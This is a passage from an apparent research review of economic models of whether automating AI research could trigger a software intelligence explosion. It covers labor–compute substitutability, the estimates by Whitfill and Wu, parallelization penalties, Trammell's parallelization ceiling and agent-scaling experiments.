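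Davidson credits Greenblatt with an extreme example in which unlimited AI workers do a neural network's calculations themselves instead of running the experiment on a computer. In principle, labor could then replace compute entirely. Davidson does not think this is feasible, and since AI workers run on chips, it would be a very wasteful way to move compute from workers to experiments. More practically, he suggests that research can advance in several ways, such as better scaffolding or extrapolation from small experiments, and that companies will choose whichever needs the least compute.

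Davidson relies mostly on a judgment about the ceiling on speed. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He notes that someone who thinks chips already limit research severely can accept a low ceiling and reject his range.

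### Whether today's companies are balanced

Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's table both need an assumption about the current weights of labor and compute. Equal weights mean that a 1% increase in either input would help research equally today. If compute had a weight of 0.1, because companies were short of people and had chips to spare, a σ of 0.7 would put the ceiling at 215 times today's pace. With a compute weight of 0.9, the ceiling would be 1.3 times today's pace.

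One critic of the CES argument imagined a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher. By the same reasoning, that researcher could conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues would make progress only a few times faster, which is absurd because real companies already progress far faster than one slow person could. Davidson replied that labor and compute are roughly balanced at real companies, which pay very high salaries to attract researchers and whose researchers keep asking for more compute. The lone researcher would have no use for more chips, so equal weights on labor and compute would not describe his company.

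The critic's historical argument is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labor has grown by three or four. If σ is 0.7, the inputs are balanced today, and the ratio of compute to labor used to be 10,000 times lower, then labor's weight at the earlier date was about 2%. Hiring 10% more researchers would have raised research effort by only 0.2%. This implies that additional AI researchers were nearly useless in the early 2010s, which is hard to believe. Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple CES function and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2.

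Davidson had a version of the ceiling argument that avoids this objection. Companies may lack experiments close in size to their largest training runs, which are far larger than they were a decade ago. The number of these experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, so it has not far outgrown the supply of labor. He guessed that labor had grown about 100-fold in a decade, or about tenfold after adjusting for lower average quality and the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel.

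The critic's best reply was to imagine a company with OpenAI's resources whose researchers think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. If that company would progress much more slowly than OpenAI, a company with much better researchers than OpenAI's should progress much faster, unless the gains from better researchers happen to stop at today's human level. Davidson considered this the strongest objection to the near-frontier version. A defender of that version would have to claim that the slow company couldn't use extra chips, but it could at least automate the search for better designs or run all its experiments at large scale.

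### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The ceiling argument also assumes that one input stays fixed, which Davidson disputes in a note for Forethought. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both research inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then that r exceeds 1, even if labor and experiments are strong complements.

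Whitfill and Wu accepted this point for the version of their model that uses raw compute. The point depends on efficiency improving equally for running AI workers and for running experiments. If one improves more slowly, a low σ makes it the bottleneck. Running AI workers is inference, whereas many experiments are small training runs, so their efficiency could easily improve at different rates.

The point fails if useful experiments must keep up with frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

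N = x·E/C

where E is experiment compute, C is training compute and x measures how far researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run is just as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. Better algorithms make experiments and the final run more efficient in the same proportion, so they cancel out of the ratio and leave N unchanged.

A company could avoid a shortage of near-frontier experiments by no longer training larger models and using its efficiency gains to train equally capable models with less compute. Davidson also argues that if the near-frontier view were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. He says that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. This is decent evidence against a severe shortage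 of such experiments, though researchers may have compensated by learning more from small runs. The argument also depends on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute within leading companies, for which the data are poor.

### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with an estimate from AI companies themselves. They assume that a company chooses its mix of researchers and experiment compute to get a given amount of research at the lowest cost. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company should buy more of it per employee, and σ determines how much more. With w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the relationship is

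ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, a company with a σ of 0.7 buys five times as much compute per employee, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. With a σ of 1, it buys ten times as much and the budget shares stay the same. With a σ above 1, compute's share rises.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor in this period.

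| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu measured it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data provider | Includes staff outside research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by company and year | A year without a major model gets the previous year's figure |
| Experiment compute | One third of training compute | Applies one report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year |
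| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings and salary websites for the rest | The remaining wages involve much guesswork |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental price per unit of computation | Requires guesses about which chips each company used |

The first version of the regression uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.583, with a standard error of 0.341. Labor and compute would then be strong substitutes. The second version replaces E with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds a term for training compute:

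ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln C

Here the estimate is −0.103, with a standard error of 0.176. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu also calculated standard errors that allow for their uncertainty about the data. These are larger (0.657 and 0.419), but the two estimates are still far apart.

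They repeated both regressions on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labor costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
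| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That holds for the second column but less so for the first, where the estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1 and the last estimate is below 1.

That last estimate accounts for better software by assuming that software efficiency doubles every eight months. The effective price of compute then falls faster, so the same growth in compute per employee implies a weaker response to price. The adjustment seems incomplete, because better software should also raise the effective quantity of compute, and the regression appears to adjust only the price. If all the series followed steady trends, adjusting both would give a σ of about 1.5. Only the lower value, 0.89, would imply a ceiling on how far more labor can make up for scarce compute.

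### Why one set of data gives two answers

A hypothetical example shows how the two versions can give such different results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, frontier training runs grow 1,000-fold, and a company responds by using 400 times as much experiment compute per employee.

In the raw-compute version, a tenfold fall in price goes with a 400-fold rise in quantity, which implies a σ of about 2.6. The company seems to replace labor with compute readily as compute gets cheaper.

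We can also count near-frontier experiments. An experiment that uses 1% of the compute of a frontier run is 1,000 times as large as before, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company runs 0.4 times as many of them per employee. A 2.5-fold cut in response to a hundredfold price rise implies a σ of about 0.2, so the company seems unable to do without experiments even at a much higher price.

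Both versions start from the fact that companies have bought enormous amounts of compute per employee. In the first version, they bought it because chips became cheap, while in the second they needed it because useful experiments became larger. Prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Whitfill and Wu lean toward the near-frontier version for one statistical reason. If the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so changes it drastically. They also note that adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

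### Problems with the estimates

The way Whitfill and Wu measured experiment compute seriously weakens their near-frontier estimate. They set E to a third of C for every company and year, so E/C never changes, and neither does the number of near-frontier experiments if x is constant. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed over time.

The assumption also inflates the regression's fit. Experiment compute on the left-hand side is training compute divided by three, so including training compute on the right explains most of the variation almost automatically. The R² of 0.98 is therefore no evidence for complements. If σ were zero and E/C constant, the equation would reduce to a constant headcount at each company, but AI companies have hired rapidly. The regression can fit this growth only because it does not require the coefficient on training compute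 to equal 1 − σ.

Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the real ratio of experiment compute to training compute. In Whitfill's later compute-only forecast with Snodin and Becker, final training runs use a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Experiments would then use nine times as much compute as training, which is 27 times the ratio in Whitfill's study with Wu. Part of the difference may come from what companies count as training.

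A reader also noticed that the method's estimate of total compute is far too low. It implies that OpenAI's experiment compute was worth about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that undercounting by a constant factor would change only the regression's constant, not σ. This is correct only if the undercount does not vary with relative prices, which have followed a strong trend. They agreed that the discrepancy should lower confidence in the estimates.

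Another criticism concerns the assumption that companies minimize costs. A company can't always hire as fast as it would like, and it may get discounts on large orders of chips or buy them early for future customers or automated research. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18%. A company minimizing its costs would then spend about 2.4 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader estimated that Anthropic actually spends 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute, about a ninth of the predicted ratio.

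Whitfill and Wu responded that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. With this salary-to-compute ratio of 0.7, the mismatch falls to about 3.5. They accepted that slow hiring and bulk discounts could bias σ, and suggested adding the previous year's labor to the regression as a partial remedy.

They also agreed that σ might change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, software progress could accelerate for a while and then reach a limit. A single estimate for 2014–2024 would miss this, and the study's 27 observations from four companies are too few to track a changing σ. Four companies are also too few for reliable standard errors grouped by company, and most of the variation in the data comes from every company scaling up at the same time.

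Together, these problems mean the study provides little evidence on whether σ is above or below 1. It does show that the answer depends heavily on how a modeler defines the compute input, a definition that earlier arguments over the value of ρ mostly took for granted.

### What companies spend on researchers and compute

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, used research spending to estimate the weights on compute and labor. In a competitive market, the share of the research budget that goes to compute should equal the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. They put this share at 0.59 to 0.75, with a central value of 0.67. The low end matches OpenAI's reported spending in 2024.

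The appendix to the compute-only forecast treats the 0.67 as labor's weight, but in Ho and Whitfill's calculation it is the weight on compute. Labor's weight is then about a third, within the range Kwa assumed. The correction also weakens the case for a software-only acceleration, because multiplying labor's weight by the forecast's r of 0.95 gives about 0.3 instead of 0.64, much further below the threshold of 1.

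Ho and Whitfill point out that when chips are fixed, a Cobb-Douglas function with a labor weight of one third cuts the effective returns to AI labor by a factor of three. All of their estimates then fall below the level needed for an explosion. Showing that σ is high enough to remove the ceiling is therefore not enough to show that an explosion would happen. With σ at exactly 1 and this labor weight, r would also have to be above 3.

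One year's budget is enough to estimate the weights but not σ. Estimating σ requires data on how compute's share of the budget changes as compute gets cheaper. A constant share would point to σ = 1 in the raw-compute version. As the critic of the CES argument noted, a σ well below 1 implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but the opposite seems to have happened. The near-frontier version could again reconcile a low σ with this trend, because companies need to buy more compute just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

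### What researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, about abundant AI labor. The researchers imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which is 900 times the original labor. In this scenario, experiment and training compute kept growing at their usual rates, and the company had enough additional compute to run the copies.

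Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so more labor would not bring an enormous speedup. Another thought that fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model for a particular purpose, uses little compute and has a greater shortage of talent. Companies with abundant AI workers could then produce many more specialized models.

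If labor and compute have equal weights, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labor, the low end of their estimates, implies a σ of about 0.5. A 20-fold speedup, the high end, implies about 0.93. Both values are below 1, so with equal weights the whole range implies that labor and compute are complements. But a Cobb-Douglas function with a labor weight between 0.10 and 0.44 gives the same range of speedups, and it puts no ceiling on the speedup from adding labor.

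The answers may also reflect limits other than compute. An experiment that takes a week to run delays a project by a week even if the company has plenty of idle chips. Duplicated work among the copies would also reduce the speedup. If respondents had either problem in mind, their answers make σ look lower than it is. The sample is also small. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks the group best represents researchers who expect relatively fast progress.

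### Long-run fits to AI progress

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compared a Cobb-Douglas function with several decades of data. They measured labor by employment in computing occupations and compute by the total US stock of computing power, assuming that AI research used a constant fraction of it. Payroll accounts for about 80% of value added in US research and development organizations, so they gave labor an exponent of 0.80 and compute 0.20.

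If compute doubles every two years, an exponent of 0.20 means that it contributes a doubling of output every ten years. The numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled at about that rate. The function explains 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers, but only 66–79% for measures of AI performance, including image recognition and computer chess. Benchmark performance has doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than patents and papers over the full period. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing has grown, citing the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, which rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

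The fit shows that a Cobb-Douglas function is compatible with the long-run record, but it does not test σ. Douglas and Verstyuk chose the function in advance, took the exponents from payroll data and estimated only a constant for each measure of output. They did not check whether a CES function with a lower σ would fit better. They also give compute a weight of only 0.20, while Ho and Whitfill give it 0.67. The lower figure describes research organizations in general, many of which use few chips, so the higher one is probably more accurate for a leading AI company.

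A more general problem with historical evidence is that compute has grown faster than research labor for decades, so the data show how well plentiful chips make up for a shortage of people. Automation would create the opposite situation, with plentiful labor and scarce chips. A CES function has the same σ in both directions, but in real research one kind of substitution might be easier than the other. Researchers may always find some use for more chips, as the example of the slow company suggests, while extra researchers eventually run out of useful things to do with a small cluster.

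### Whether small experiments predict large ones

If researchers could learn as much from ever-smaller experiments, x would rise and a shortage of near-frontier experiments would matter less. AI labor might raise x by designing better small experiments. But even a large x does not remove the ceiling if it stays constant. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x affects neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions for an explosion.

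Companies already test most ideas on small models first. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that coding time usually limits small experiments more than compute does, so faster coding would let companies run many more of them. This supports a high σ for small experiments. But the researchers also described techniques that work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a laboratory limited to small models could have rejected it.

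Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for the smallest model on which a technique starts to work. However, they can't know that size in advance, and a few techniques that work only at large scale could account for much of the progress. The share of total efficiency gains that small experiments would have identified therefore matters more than the share of successful ideas they would have identified, and it may be much lower.

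### A trial with random compute budgets

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different compute budgets at random to see how much innovation each achieves, along with tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cutting compute is much easier than hiring a thousand times as many researchers, and it creates the same imbalance. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, a team that works 2.5 times as slowly with a tenth of the chips would work four times as fast with ten times the labor and its original chips. (One AI researcher's guess, based partly on informal polling, was a slowdown of about this size.)

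Larger compute cuts would make σ easier to estimate. With equal weights and σ at 2.58, a team that loses 99% of its compute keeps about 35% of its research speed. It keeps 10% at σ = 1 and 1% if labor and compute are perfect complements.

To separate the raw-compute version from the near-frontier one, a trial would have to vary C as well as E, because cutting E alone also lowers E/C. The organizers could give teams with equal staff and time random compute budgets and, independently, random target sizes for the training run in which their improvements must work. They would then train models at each target size and measure how much compute the improvements saved.

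In the raw-compute version, a team's results depend on its compute budget but not on the size of the target. In the near-frontier version, making the target ten times larger reduces results as much as cutting the budget to a tenth. Checking the results at large scale is the expensive part. Ho and Whitfill note that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so few organizations outside the leading AI companies could carry it out.

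## How much do additional researchers add when they work in parallel?

A company with ten times as many researchers would make less than ten times the progress, even if every new researcher had enough chips. Models represent this loss by raising research labor to a power below 1, called the parallelization exponent, λ. Its value matters most if AI takes over research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, estimates that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

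| Increase in labor | Worth at λ = 0.7 | Worth at λ = 0.5 | Worth at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100-fold | 25 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 126 | 32 | 16 |

Going from thousands of researchers to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase. Even if compute were unlimited and research never got harder, two forecasters who chose exponents of 0.7 and 0.4 for the number of researchers would disagree by a factor of eight about how much research would speed up.

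### Duplicated work, coordination and waiting

Part of the loss comes from duplication. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Two research teams that write the same paper produce little more than one team would, because everyone can already use the first copy.

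Researchers can avoid duplication by dividing up the work, but then they have to agree on who does what, follow one another's results and fit the pieces together. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 people form almost 500,000. Managers reduce the number of conversations by organizing people into teams, but this slows communication between teams.

Some steps also have to happen in order. Each stage of a training run starts from the result of the stage before, and researchers can't design a good follow-up experiment until they have seen the results of the first. More staff and chips let a company run more experiments at once, but don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

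### Faster researchers and more researchers

A researcher who works twice as fast can run one experiment, learn from it and run a second in the time a colleague needs for the first. Two researchers working side by side have to choose both experiments in advance. This is why doubling speed is worth more than doubling headcount. If n is the number of workers relative to today and s is their speed, the labor input is

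s·n^λ

The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed, because working twice as fast for a year is like working at the normal pace for two years. To match a doubling of speed, a company needs 2^(1/λ) times as many people, which is 2.7 times as many if λ is 0.7, four times as many if it is 0.5 and 5.7 times as many if it is 0.4. Researchers get the full benefit of working faster only if their experiments also run faster, since otherwise they still have to wait for training runs to finish.

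The distinction between faster workers and more workers makes a large difference for AI, which may provide both. The superhuman coder in the AI 2027 forecast runs as 30 agents for each engineer, each 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. If λ is 0.5, the agents' labor input is 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164 times that of one such engineer. A modeler who treats the agents as 900 such engineers gets only 900^0.5, or 30 times.

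A reader of Davidson's 2023 takeoff report also objected to how its model applies the parallelization penalty to the whole output of the research equation. If an AI assistant automates coding and the same number of researchers all work twice as fast, the model reduces the gain as if they were doing more work in parallel.

### What a reported uplift counts

"Twice the coding" from AI can mean the equivalent of twice as many coders (parallel uplift) or coding that goes twice as fast (serial uplift). At a λ of 0.5, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, so twice as many coders make coding 1.41 times as fast, and ten times as many make it 3.2 times as fast.

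The AI Futures Model estimates that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many coders at the start of 2026, which is the parallel uplift. Applying λ reduces this to a serial uplift of 1.34. One of the modelers specified that the imaginary extra engineers come with all the staff needed to coordinate them.

The effect on research as a whole is smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research requires more than labor, so its output usually rises less than AI's uplift on human tasks. Kwa, whose model leaves out the intermediate step, has said that he calculates the change in research pace by raising effective labor to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. If AI multiplied all research labor by 1.8, his range would make research 6% to 19% faster. Uplifts of 1.8, 1.34 and about 1.1 can therefore all describe the same AI system.

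Kwa estimated in July 2026 that AI had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. If this means that each researcher works 2.5 times as fast, then at a λ of 0.5 each is worth 2.5², or 6.25, researchers without AI. In his February model, AI would have to do 84% of research tasks to provide that much labor, but only 60% if the gain were equivalent to having 2.5 times as many researchers. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, because researchers who supervise several agents at once get part of their gain from parallel work.

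### Where the values come from

Forecasters have little evidence for the values they use. AI Futures uses a default of 0.5 for coding labor, Davidson's takeoff model uses 0.7, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for research across the whole economy. One forecaster chose 0.4, which he described as about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering but did not name them.

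Historical growth rates can't settle the matter because λ is hard to separate from the difficulty exponent, β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines its λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, the long-run formula gives productivity growth of

(0.75/2.4) × 4% = 1.25%

which matches the rate that the essay assumes. But halving both exponents gives exactly the same growth, and so does any other pair with the same ratio.

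The two versions differ in how quickly progress responds to a jump in research labor. A hundredfold increase in researchers initially speeds up progress 32-fold if λ is 0.75, but only 5.6-fold if λ is 0.375. If the increase is permanent, productivity eventually reaches 4.2 times what it would otherwise have been in both versions, because that depends only on the ratio. Forecasters therefore need to know λ itself to predict when the gains will arrive. The best evidence would come from measuring progress carefully after a sudden change in staff, but there are few such cases because research has grown steadily in the past.

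An economy-wide value of λ also may not apply to a single AI company. Competing firms keep secrets, so they duplicate one another's work more than colleagues do. A critic of Davidson's report noted that Microsoft and Google won't merge their AI workforces, and that giving every researcher a brilliant assistant doesn't stop rivals from pursuing the same goals. This supports a low λ for the industry as a whole, but a company whose agents all read the same notes could have a higher one.

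Some forecasters have proposed mapping in more detail how research results depend on one another. Extra workers can do little if most discoveries rest on a long chain of earlier ones, but they can do a lot if many discoveries are independent or a company can pay to work around a slow step. The forecaster who chose 0.4 doubted that invented maps would add much to looking at how parallel AI research already is.

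### Whether more code becomes more finished work

There is newer evidence from companies' use of coding tools, though it is not about research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would use AI to double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for checking before they are added to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

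Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI tools. They removed company-wide trends by comparing these developers with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining increase came with accumulated use.

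The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. However, developers chose when and how much to use AI, and other statistical methods give smaller effects, one of them indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues regard the company, which didn't limit spending on AI tools, as an unusually favorable case.

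Code review absorbed much of the cost.

| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing code, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 22% longer from first change to completion than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. Completion times also rose across the company. The company had three times as many pull requests and each took longer on average, so more than three times as many must have been in progress at once.

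The company's gain is thus closer to parallel uplift than to serial uplift. If a λ of 0.5 applied to this kind of work, the 2.09-fold increase would raise the pace 1.45-fold, and the main estimate of 1.46 would raise it 1.21-fold. He and colleagues did not measure how much the additional code accomplished, so their results can't confirm these smaller estimates. They found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but this measure misses many defects and any harm to the code's long-term quality.

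A completed pull request is also only a step toward a finished product. If a company wrote three times as much code but released only 1.5 times as much finished software, a forecaster who estimated its software output from the amount of code would be too high by a factor of two.

The equivalent of review in AI research is deciding which experimental results to trust and build on. If people keep doing this by hand, it will delay research as AI produces more results. The software company avoided much of the delay by automating review, which suggests that the penalty on parallel work depends partly on the available tools and can change within months.

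### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

In a July 2026 argument, Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, says he thinks a constant λ is implausible because it means that every doubling of research labor speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. In his example, a robot factory can hire any number of today's engineers with today's tools, but it still can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers must identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

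In the Jones equation, a large enough workforce could double software efficiency in ten minutes. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that it doubles every 230 days. At a λ of 0.5, doubling it in ten minutes would require about a billion times the staff. Forecasters don't consider workforces that large, but the thousandfold increase implied by GovAI's figures would reduce the doubling time to about a week. A company whose important experiments take several weeks to run would struggle to progress that fast.

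A constant exponent also fits badly when some steps must happen in order, as in a project where a tenth of the work is strictly sequential and people can divide the rest perfectly.

| Workers | Speed relative to one worker | λ that would give the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.17 |

A researcher would estimate a λ of about 0.7 from observing teams of ten and about 0.5 from observing teams of a hundred. Either estimate would greatly overstate what a million workers could do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a milder version of this problem, in which a growing AI workforce does the easily divided tasks first and is left with those that are harder to divide.

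Trammell proposes that useful research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or what he calls parallelization technology. This is the means of dividing, coordinating and combining work, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once, or software that organizes teams of AI agents. A simple way to add his idea to the Jones equation is to write P for the largest research input that current tools can put to use:

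dS/dt = k·S^(1−β)·min(R, P)^λ

If R is smaller than P, this is the ordinary equation. Once R exceeds P, further researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

Now suppose AI has automated research and the supply of chips is fixed, so that R grows in proportion to S. Let P grow as S^q, where q measures how readily progress in AI also improves the tools for parallel work. When P is the limit, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

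S^(λq − β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if q is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r. The table shows this for λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 (so r = 2), with R already at the ceiling.

| q | Growth rate after S has risen tenfold, relative to the starting rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first three rows are Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the usual conclusion holds and progress explodes. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but that rate won't keep rising.

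Estimates of r are still useful in this framework, because if r is below 1, progress on fixed chips slows down even without a ceiling. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on q, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied. He thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually limited progress more than a shortage of parallelization technology has, so past progress is little help in estimating q. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay one.

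His argument is convincing for very large workforces, but the ceiling might not bind during the period that most timeline models cover, when AI labor is growing but people still do some of the research. Nobody has measured P for an AI company. A forecaster could reasonably keep λ constant for a tenfold or hundredfold increase in labor, and trust that assumption much less for a millionfold increase.

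### AI copies as colleagues

Trammell acknowledges that AI workers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and notes, without years of education or weeks of introduction to a project, and they can share code and experiment logs. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He thinks switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively.

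In the equation above, such a jump raises P but may not change q. If P rises tenfold and there are enough AI researchers to use it, progress becomes 3.2 times as fast when λ is 0.5. Whether progress then accelerates still depends on how quickly the tools keep improving.

One commentator on Trammell's argument expects AI systems eventually to share their internal states directly instead of writing messages to one another, which would remove most of the remaining coordination overhead. Experiments would still take time to run, and there are far too many possible experiments to solve that problem by using enough chips to run them all at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each with only two possible values, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

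AI copies are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but this also makes them more likely to duplicate one another's ideas. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one participant objected that every human researcher brings new ideas, training and experience, while AI workers are identical clones. Another replied that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel rather than repeat one task to improve accuracy, and compared them to duplicates of a talented researcher at a leading company.

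Both points seem right for different kinds of work. A hundred copies of an excellent engineer could build a hundred different experiments, but they would tend to agree on which experiments are worth building and share the same blind spots. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current systems and suggests that two great physicists with different views might advance a field faster than a hundred copies of one of them. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently. At least until then, λ may be higher for implementing experiments than for choosing them.

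### Measuring the penalty with AI agents

AI companies are already adding parallel labor quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures an input, and people were still supplying much of the labor at the start of those six months, so it doesn't directly measure how much additional research the company got.

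Trammell suggests measuring how much additional parallel researchers contribute by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would record how much progress each group makes in a fixed period, find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and see whether better coordination tools move that point. He also suggests studying whether past improvements to NanoGPT depend on one another, because those that do probably had to be made in sequence, while independent ones could have been made by people working at the same time.

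The experiment has to separate λ from β. A larger group makes more progress in a fixed period, so it reaches harder problems, which makes the additional agents look less useful than they are. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same target would avoid this, because every group would have to make the same amount of progress. In the Jones equation, that time is proportional to n^(−λ), whatever the value of β. If one agent needs 100 hours and a hundred agents need ten, λ is 0.5. If a thousand agents also need ten hours, adding more agents has stopped helping.

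The organizers would also have to decide how to divide compute among the agents. If total compute stays fixed as agents are added, the result mixes the penalty on parallel work with the effect of scarcer experiment compute. Giving each agent its own compute budget isolates the penalty.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the futurist Naam, compares existing experiments with groups of agents to the assumptions in models that predict an intelligence explosion. Naam finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder problems, where the gains often shrink quickly and may stop altogether. At 100 agents, the measured gains on hard problems are already far below what the models assume, and the gap becomes enormous when he extrapolates both to a billion agents.

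The comparison at 100 agents deserves more weight than the one at a billion, which is far outside the data. Naam says that he has less experimental evidence than he would like and that the returns may change. Also, λ does not quite measure a group's ability to solve a harder problem. Much AI research consists of moderately difficult improvements, and making those improvements faster would count as progress in the Jones equation. Naam's evidence bears more directly on whether large numbers of agents can produce the occasional breakthrough that no single agent could.

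Many people attribute OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, to a large swarm of agents. To learn how much the swarm's size mattered, someone would have to give the same problem to a smaller group for the same length of time.

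## How fast does software progress get harder?

Even with plenty of chips and perfectly coordinated researchers, a company would find each gain in software efficiency harder to get than the last. AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data, each of which a company can do only once. The effect of the difficulty exponent, β, on a forecast depends on its size relative to λ, here the exponent on total research input, so forecasters usually estimate their ratio, r.

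### Why the threshold is 1

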